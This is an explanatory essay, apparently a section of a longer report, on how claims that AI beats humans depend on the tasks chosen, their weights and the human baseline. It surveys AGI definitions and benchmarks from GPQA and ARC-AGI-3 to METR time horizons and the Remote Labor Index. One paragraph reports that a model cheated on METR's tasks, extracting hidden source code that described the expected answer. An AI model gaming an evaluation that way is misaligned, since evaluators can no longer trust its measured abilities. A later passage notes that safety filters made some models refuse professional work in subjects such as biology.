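An AI system that proves theorems no mathematician had proved, but explains them badly, is better than mathematicians at one part of their work and worse at another. Whether it is "better at mathematics" depends on how much each part counts. A claim that AI is better than people "across tasks" raises the same problem on a larger scale. It is incomplete until someone specifies which tasks are included, how much weight each has, how to combine the scores, and what human level the system has to reach.

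### One system and five tasks

Suppose a system scores 5, 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.4 times the expert level on five tasks. If the tasks count equally, its average score is twice the expert level. It beats the expert on four of the five tasks but reaches only 0.4 of the expert level on the other, so anyone who needs all five done well can't rely on it.

The highest score raises the mean a lot, and the other four average only 1.25. The mean can also be the wrong way to combine the scores. Suppose they measure speed, and a job includes all five tasks, each of which takes an expert an hour. The system takes about 12, 30, 40, 55 and 150 minutes, or 4 hours 47 minutes in total, so it does the job only 5 percent faster than the expert, who takes five hours. If the expert did the fifth task and the system did the others, the job would take about 3 hours 17 minutes.

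The result also depends on the weights. If the weakest task counted for 70 percent of the total and the others shared the rest equally, the mean would fall to exactly 1. Weights can also change unnoticed, because they depend on how finely a tester divides the work. If a tester split the system's best task into ten smaller ones and the system scored 5 on each, its mean would rise to 3.9 and it would beat the expert on 93 percent of the tasks. Splitting the worst task in the same way would lower the same system's mean to 0.97 and its share to 29 percent.

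A median adult who scored 0.3 on every task would lose to the system on all five, while a team that scored 1.6 on every task would lose on only two.

Even a ratio such as "5 times the expert level" depends on what the tester counts. If a doctor is right in 90 percent of cases and a program is right in 98 percent, the doctor makes five times as many errors, but the program gives only 1.09 times as many correct answers.

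### Levels of performance and generality

Percentiles avoid this problem with units. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) ranks systems by how their performance compares with people's. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems must perform at least at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates breadth separately, as narrow or general, so AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso system and the first version of ChatGPT as a general but emerging one.

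Percentiles don't distinguish a program that barely beats the world champion from one that could give the champion a large handicap. The division into narrow and general is also coarse. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a class between them for "specialized generalists", such as language models adapted for medicine.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides breadth more finely. Its scale runs from G.0, for a system that can do nothing, through a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3), to most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all of them (G.5). The paper puts AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's driverless car at G.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, at G.3. At the higher levels a system only has to "successfully operate" in each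 domain, with no percentile set, so a mediocre generalist can rank above an excellent specialist. That is reasonable for helping regulators judge how widely a system's effects could spread, but a system's level does little to show whether it outperforms people.

Genewein and colleagues, whose definitions of AGI and superintelligence appear in section 1, add that a system that only matched experts across a broad range of fields would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, because no individual is an expert in everything.

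Other definitions differ in how many failures they allow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes AI that does most tasks at expert level from "full" AGI, which does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above that level. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) allows no failures: it models tasks as games and calls a system superhuman only if it beats the human in at least one game, never loses to the human, and never plays in a way experts judge below average. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AGI should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes this to require parity across the whole range of cognitive abilities.

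To apply these definitions to the worked example, suppose the five tasks stand for all cognitive work and an expert is someone at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Suppose also that a well-educated adult scores 0.5 on each task and the median adult scores 0.3.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median human level on most cognitive tasks | Yes, on all five |
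| Expert AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | Yes, if four out of five is enough |
| G.4 (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Successful operation in most cognitive domains | Yes |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult's level across the board | No, because of the fifth task |
| Full AGI (*Keep the Future Human*) | Expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks | No |
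| Superhuman AGI (*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*) | Never worse than the human | No |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Better than large groups of experts on virtually all tasks | No |

The system therefore counts as an expert-level AGI under one definition and not as an AGI at all under another. None of these definitions uses the mean score. A system that scored 1.01 on one task and 1 on the other four could count as superhuman under the strictest rule, because it would never be worse than an expert, even though its mean would be only 1.002. The system in the example fails that rule despite a mean of 2.0.

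### An average over every possible task

Legg and Hutter's score, described in section 2, avoids the need to choose tasks by including every environment a computer could simulate and giving simpler ones more weight. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that the weights can't be equal because there are infinitely many environments. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another counts about a millionth as much.

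They favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers for k from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. The observations fit both rules, so the agent needs some other reason to choose between them. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that choose the simpler rule, at least on average.

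An environment's complexity in this sense doesn't determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a world full of intricate patterns that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing this world takes a long program, but even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

The measure fixes the tasks, the weights and the rule for combining scores. It can in theory rank two agents, but it doesn't set a human level, so the ranking doesn't show where people would come.

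Nobody can compute an agent's exact score. One obstacle is the number of environments, though *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that a practical test could use a large sample of them. The weights are a deeper problem, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest one that produces an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those will ever finish running. The same paper suggests favouring environments that a computer can produce quickly, instead of those with the shortest descriptions.

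The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the rules of Go, a program that simulates Go could be very short, so Go would count for much more than in a language without one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions one of Legg and Hutter's suggestions, to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states as the standard. This would stop people from choosing a language that favours their own system, but there is no particular reason to expect the smallest machine to give most weight to the tasks people care about.

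Genewein and colleagues use the measure as a guide to what intelligence means and don't try to calculate it. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the measure much more relevant to a comparison with people, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are. They also note that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI, the ideal agent from section 2, on a narrow set of tests, but that AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set grows broader.

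### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that generality is the wrong goal for AI because specialisation has advantages. They say people aren't general either, because evolution shaped them for tasks that helped them survive, such as moving around, which is why they find walking easy and chess hard. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better isn't particularly difficult. They think people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots.

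They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem. A system with limited energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. They expect a system that had to do both protein folding and laundry folding to do worse at each task than a specialist.

They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

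Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and Musk may be right about what a brain could learn in principle, but Goldfeder and colleagues are right that this doesn't make people good at many tasks in practice.

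A better reply is that the theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern for any learner to find, but the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Someone who learns to read can use that skill in law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete for the same resources. Finding out which effect is larger for a particular system requires testing that system, because the answer can't be derived from the theorem.

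A general system can also be made of specialists. Some language models already send different inputs to different groups of parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues favour combining specialists where a job needs several of them. How the combined system divides the work internally doesn't matter when comparing it with people. As with Kevin Kelly's argument about trade-offs, a generalist could lose to every specialised program at its own task and still beat people.

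Their emphasis on learning does improve on comparing a single set of scores. Suppose a second system scores only 0.9 on all five tasks but can raise any of them to 1.5 with a day's practice. Today it loses to the expert on every task, while the first system beats the expert on four. Within five days, the second system would beat the expert on all five.

Legg and Hutter's measure takes learning into account because it adds up all of an agent's rewards, including those it earns while still making mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round. Another averages only 0.2 for 80 rounds while it experiments, and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 rounds and leads from then on, so the length of the test determines which agent scores higher.

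Superhuman adaptable intelligence still requires the four choices. A system has to be able to succeed at "any task humans can do", which is a very large set. Among tasks that people can't do, Goldfeder and colleagues count only useful ones, but they leave open what makes a task useful. A system will also learn some skills faster than others, so a tester needs a way to combine the speeds. It also matters who does the adapting, because if engineers spend six months collecting examples and retraining a system, its new skill is partly the result of their labour.

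### Whoever picks the tasks

Aguilera Briones objects that many claims about AGI let the person making the claim choose the tasks, and so choose a benchmark that gives the desired verdict. The paper's main example is the claim that AI systems have already reached AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim if a favourable set of tasks was enough. The claim failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but covers ten areas of ability, because the systems were very weak at storing long-term memories.

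The five-task example lets both sides choose tasks that favour their view. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of the tasks, and in 15 of them the system beats the expert on every task chosen. A sceptic could choose the system's two weakest tasks, on which it averages 0.75.

Whether an AI system counts as AGI can have financial consequences. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft reportedly let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They didn't give their reasons, but a company with a financial interest in whether AGI has been reached shouldn't be the only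 one to decide.

Aguilera Briones favours fixing the range of domains before testing and declaring any later change. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly starts from a list of human cognitive abilities, on the grounds that existing tests miss part of the range and lack robust comparisons with people. Drawing tasks at random from a long published list would also help, but only if the sample was large. A system that beat experts on 80 percent of the list would win on every task in a random sample of five about a third of the time. With 100 random tasks, its share of wins would usually be within 8 percentage points of 80 percent.

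Supporters of the claim can answer that strict definitions are choices too. If a system already does most of what educated adults are paid to do, also requiring a human-like memory may just raise the standard after the system has met it. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to adopt, and asks only that people make it openly.

The objection also has less force when a system's scores are all above or all below the expert level. If the fifth score in the example were 1.05 instead of 0.4, no selection or weighting of the tasks could bring the average down to the expert level, so a critic would have to find a task outside the list. Even when the scores are mixed, people can publish all of them and leave out the verdict. A hospital that wants help reading scans, for example, needs the score for that task and doesn't need to know whether the system is an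 AGI.

### Physical and social tasks

Most of these definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues count physical abilities towards a system's generality but don't require them. Genewein and colleagues set robotics aside, although "virtually all" domains of human activity would presumably include physical work such as plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks isn't really general. They mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

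Suppose a tester adds five physical tasks to the example and the system scores 0.1 on each. Its mean falls from 2.0 to 1.05, and the share of tasks on which it beats the expert falls from 80 percent to 40, so it no longer reaches expert level on most tasks. The tester also has to decide how many physical tasks to add. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a scheme that divides spatial tasks into those at the scale of centimetres, metres and kilometres. Under that scheme, an agent trained to stitch wounds will fail at planning a city, so one physical task can't represent the rest.

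Leaving out physical tasks makes sense when the question is how well AI can think, since a mathematician who becomes paralysed is no worse at mathematics. Physical tasks should be included when the question is whether AI could replace human labour, because so many jobs involve working with one's hands. A system without a body could still have physical effects through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a "mediated" environment, in which humans have to interpret the system's output or act on it. Such a system might design better experiments than any scientist, but it would still need technicians to carry them out.

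Social tasks are harder to leave out because they make up much of office work, care and teaching. According to The Decoder, Morris and colleagues want tests to use tasks that people value, including for social and artistic reasons. Some social tasks have measurable results, such as persuasion by text, where AI has already outperformed professionals. Others depend on who does them, like the human singing in section 4. For example, a patient may want a human to sit with her.

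Including a task like this makes it impossible for AI to be better than people at everything, but only because the task specifies that a person must do it. It would be more informative to measure what the visit achieves, such as whether the patient is less anxious afterwards, and to record separately how much she minds that the visitor is a machine.

Testers also have to decide which people the system should be able to deal with. In a negotiation both sides can gain, and a strategy that works against a perfectly rational opponent may offend a real one. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* therefore argues that a superhuman system should also do reasonably well among many different types of people, and has human experts judge whether its strategy is below average. This is more realistic than testing against an ideal opponent, but the result depends partly on the experts'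 opinions, and they may mark down a good strategy because no person would have tried it.

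## What benchmarks and work trials show about breadth

Most tests that AI developers report use an answer key or a program, rather than expert opinion, to check results. This makes it easy to compare systems, but it limits what the tests can show about a system that surpasses people.

### What an answer key can measure

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 people with PhD-level knowledge of the relevant field scored 65 percent on it, while the best model scored 39 percent. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 96.0 percent on a selection of the same questions. Astra has very probably passed the experts who took the test, but even a model that knew far more science could score only four points higher.

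The people who wrote the questions also supplied the answers, so the test leaves out anything that nobody knows. It is therefore much better at showing that a system has reached the human level than at showing how far the system has passed it. Mistakes in the answer key make the highest scores even less informative. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, an older exam covering many subjects, contain errors. A system that knew everything might score about 94 percent, and one that scored 100 would have had to reproduce the mistakes in the key.

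Contests with no maximum score avoid this problem. In September, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which was a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The competition can be held without anyone knowing the best possible time, so a machine can win by any margin.

A human score also depends on who took the test and under what conditions. In one study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists, the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, and the cases were unusually hard. The study is good evidence that the system beats a generalist working alone on puzzling cases. It is much weaker evidence that the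 system would beat doctors in a hospital, who would ask a specialist about such cases.

### What "humans score 100 percent" means

The ARC-AGI tests, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, require very little knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Some people solved essentially every task, according to Margondai and colleagues, but only 62 percent of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. Leading AI systems scored below 5 percent when the test came out in 2025. OpenAI now reports 95.0 percent for Astra.

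ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played them at a centre in San Francisco. Players received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed, and had one attempt at each game.

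ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In the 25 games whose results it has published in full, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, and in 15 of those games fewer than half of the players finished. The 100 percent is therefore the combined result of a panel of people, and a typical visitor to the test centre would have fallen well short of it.

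The score also depends on efficiency. At first, ARC Prize took the number of actions the second-best of about ten human players needed on each level, divided it by the number the AI needed, and squared the result, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. An AI that took 20 actions on a level the human completed in 10 would score (10/20)², or 25 percent. Partly for this reason, every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize later compared AIs with the median player among those who completed the level, which raised scores only slightly.

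ARC Prize counts only actions that change the game, so an AI can calculate for any length of time between moves. The measure also excludes what the player learned beforehand. Margondai and colleagues note that a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A model may therefore learn a new game in fewer moves than a person but have needed far more prior experience to be able to do so.

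### One model, two scores

In September 2026, Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software around the model. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to select what to record in notes that it carries through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so they fit in the model's input.

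The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than the 62.7 percent it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

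Which score to compare with people's is less obvious. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people playing a game remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so the harness that preserves the model's reasoning is arguably closer to how the human players worked. Still, the higher score of 99.9 percent should be credited to the model together with this particular kind of memory, not to the model alone.

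At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. The result is evidence that Astra exceeded human performance, not just matched it, although the people were untrained volunteers, not puzzle experts. People were also much cheaper, at about $13 per attempt at a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 on the non-public games, of which there were at most 110, so it cost at least $171 per game.

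ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, and very few tasks outside a test have all three.

### Expert questions and computer work

The other tests in OpenAI's announcement matter more to the dispute because they involve professional tasks, but OpenAI gives no human scores for them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best AI score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025. Astra has since scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. No single mathematician could be expected to solve problems from so many specialities. Astra would probably beat any individual working alone for a few days, but the people who wrote the problems would probably score 100 percent if each answered their own.

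The same difficulty affects Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. Jedlička reports that leading models often scored below 10 percent in 2025 and that some had passed 40 percent by mid-2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0 percent with tools, ahead of Astra's 57.2. Jedlička describes the results up to June as still below human experts. That is true of specialists answering questions in their own fields, but any one of them would probably do very badly on the whole exam. A model can therefore score far higher on the exam than any one person and still do worse than the right expert on many of its questions.

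OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer programs. Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes a task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score can't be compared with the roughly 72 percent of tasks that people completed in the original OSWorld, because the new version has different tasks and OpenAI's figure includes credit for partly finished ones.

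| Test | Human result | Earlier AI score | Best AI score listed by OpenAI or ARC Prize, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 65 percent, experts in the field | 39 percent (2023) | 96.0 percent, on a selection of the questions |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 62 percent of attempts | Under 5 percent (2025) | 95.0 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Every game completed by at least two people; 42 percent of attempts at the public games | Under 1 percent (March 2026) | 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness |
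| FrontierMath Tier 4 | None given | About 5 percent (July 2025) | 97.6 percent |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None given | Often under 10 percent (2025) | 65.0 percent, with tools |
| OSWorld 2.0 | None given | 65.7 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6 percent, with partial credit |

### Time horizons

METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people needed. The success rate usually falls as that time increases, and the system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may finish those tasks in minutes.

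By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours the following spring. Margondai and colleagues report that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months.

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which a system is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50 percent horizon. For a system with a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80 percent horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50 percent one,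 slightly lower than the third that the formula predicts. In February, when the best 50 percent horizons were already several hours long, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

The gap is large but may not last. If horizons double every four months and the formula holds, the 80 percent horizon will reach today's 50 percent level in about six and a half months, and the 99 percent horizon will reach it in about two years. The 99 percent estimate is much less certain, because a few faulty tasks can hide the difference between a system that fails 1 percent of attempts and one that fails 3 percent.

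METR also considered the tasks it had in May 2026 inadequate for reliably measuring time horizons above 16 hours. The next month METR (2026) couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts to cheat.

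METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks. Paying experts to spend weeks on each one would be very expensive, but using estimates makes the human side of the comparison partly a guess. Some of the abilities METR tested were still improving exponentially, though models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

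The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He says the length of the research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data come from real work, but staff choose what to give the AI and may try messier problems as it improves, which would keep its success rate down even while its abilities grew. Naam's evidence is therefore strong on the current gap between tests and work, but weaker on how fast AI is improving.

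### Do the scores rise together?

If AI systems have something like a general ability, a system that improves on one test should tend to improve on the others. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on the assumption that this is roughly true. It gives each model one number for ability, and each test one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with ability. It chooses the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. GPT-4 comes out at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and Astra at 167. The scale has no human level, so Astra's 167 doesn't show whether it is more or less capable than people.

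The individual test scores are better evidence of a general ability than the index, which would produce a number for each model whether or not such an ability existed. OpenAI's announcement lists more than 30 capability tests on which both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have a score, in subjects from chemistry to reading sheet music, and Astra did better on every one. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, but such a consistent result would still be surprising if the abilities were unrelated.

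Scores on different tests could also rise together because a newer model usually has more computing power and more training data behind it in every subject, even if each score depended on a separate skill. In the same way, schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Comparing models of about the same age from different companies removes some of this effect, and a model that does well on one test is then less consistently good at others. Gemini 3.8 Flash almost equals Astra on one coding test, with 73.8 percent against 74.1, but scores only 19.1 percent on another where Astra gets 57.9. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam but lower on FrontierMath.

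A common factor can exist alongside large differences between skills, as it does in people. The differences matter more than the average in the dispute over whether AI is only a tool, because a rising index doesn't show how well a system does the part of a job it's worst at.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the usual benchmark for comparing AI systems at programming. It has 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the AI reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the bug is fixed.

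Audits found flaws that push the scores in opposite directions. Some raise them. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models can often name the file containing the fault from the report alone, and do so far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for others, which suggests that they had seen those projects in training. Weak tests also let some wrong solutions pass. Other flaws lower the scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the original, a flawless programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84 percent, so a much higher score would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

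The score therefore can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. FrontierMath had serious faults too. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems.

These faults weaken claims about exact scores, such as whether a model gets 80 or 90 percent. They matter less for the claim that AI has improved enormously, because models have also improved on new questions and on tests whose answers are kept private. Margondai and colleagues give the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a Google model solved five of the six problems within the human time limit. The problems were new, so the model could not have been trained on them.

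### Whole pieces of paid work

An AI system that passes an exam may still be unable to do the job, so several groups have given AI complete pieces of professional work and compared the results with what people produced.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and professionals compared the results without knowing which came from an AI. Margondai and colleagues report that in 2025 the best model's work matched or beat the human expert's on just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled in a year, so newer models very probably match or beat the experts on more than half.

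The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower figure. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architectural plans, animated films, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index was released in 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, by the summer of 2026. That result predates Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

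The difference between the two tests comes partly from the kinds of work they include. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, which language models are good at producing, while many freelance projects require drawing, animation or design software. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and had no textures.

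People score 100 percent on the index by definition, because each professional's finished work sets the standard for that project. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short of the first sometimes. We don't know how often, so we can't tell how far 15.8 percent is from what an ordinary competent freelancer would achieve.

An AI that succeeds on 16 percent of projects may not be able to take over that share of the work at a profit. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. If every project used the whole allowance, each acceptable result would cost about $950 on average, compared with a mean price of $633 for the freelancers. The AI produces some acceptable results alone, but a person would still have to pick them out, because AI can't yet do that reliably. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human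 evaluators passed 6.25 percent.

The index also casts doubt on applying METR's time horizons outside software. Fable 5 and the other models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as writing down the notes of a recorded tune, but finished in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report lower scores still in *GDPx*, a newer test of agents in 11 fields that they expect to be especially valuable, including chip design, finance and law. The best agent scored 12 percent. The Turkish technology site Tamindir, in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, identifies it as Claude Opus 5.5 and reports that Astra scored 9.6 percent. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters, which make some models refuse work in subjects such as biology, lowered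 the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra, so the results partly measure what the companies permit. Companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, which gives them a reason to want tasks that current models fail. Neither account gives a human score, so 12 percent could be far below what a competent professional would score or above what most would.

### Research and housework

Research is hard to test because nobody has the answer in advance, so people have to judge the results. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a job its own researchers do. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models on code and arithmetic using millions of automatic checks, but no program can check whether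 a research direction is worth a year of someone's time.

This seems to conflict with the hundreds of mathematical results described in section 6. Both are possible if AI is very good at reaching a goal that someone can state exactly and much worse at deciding which goals are worth stating. A proof counts as a success even if nobody asked for it, but a test is a failure if METR learns nothing useful from it, even if the code runs well.

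AI is further behind humans in physical work. Margondai and colleagues quote a figure from the 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, most of which an adult does without thinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that robots struggle in unstructured surroundings, except for self-driving cars, which now operate on a large scale with promising early safety records. The exception suggests that the difficulty of physical work varies by task. Driving is a single task on marked, regulated roads, and a car mostly has to avoid touching things. A household robot has to pick up soft, fragile and unfamiliar objects in a room that nobody arranged for it.

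### A shrinking list, or the wrong tests

On one reading, the tasks where AI still trails humans are exceptions, and their number shrinks every few months. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has passed experts, it has typically risen from well below them in one to two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September, so the benchmark is no longer good evidence that machines can't learn unfamiliar rules. If this continues, AI would eventually pass humans in law, research judgement and household work too.

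The other reading is that the tests leave out much of what makes work difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test of professional work. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do the whole job. For example, a brief with the files attached doesn't test an architect's ability to find out what a client wants, persuade him to give up what isn't feasible, and remember six months later why they moved the stairs.

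The way people choose tests complicates both readings. When AI masters a benchmark, researchers build a new one and look for tasks that AI still fails, so nearly every benchmark starts with a low score. A low score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit. How fast scores then rise is also a poor guide to progress on work in general, because developers can train hardest on tasks that a computer can mark. Computers can mark both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, and scores on both rose very fast.

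The Remote Labor Index is more informative because human evaluators judge whether the work is good enough. The best score still rose sixfold in under eight months, which is hard to explain if AI improves only where there is an answer key. This favours the first reading for digital work that a client can describe in writing. The index provides little evidence about other work. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes anything that requires physical labour, months of follow-up or talking to the client, so a system that passed every project would still not have been tested as a tutor, a site manager or a nurse.
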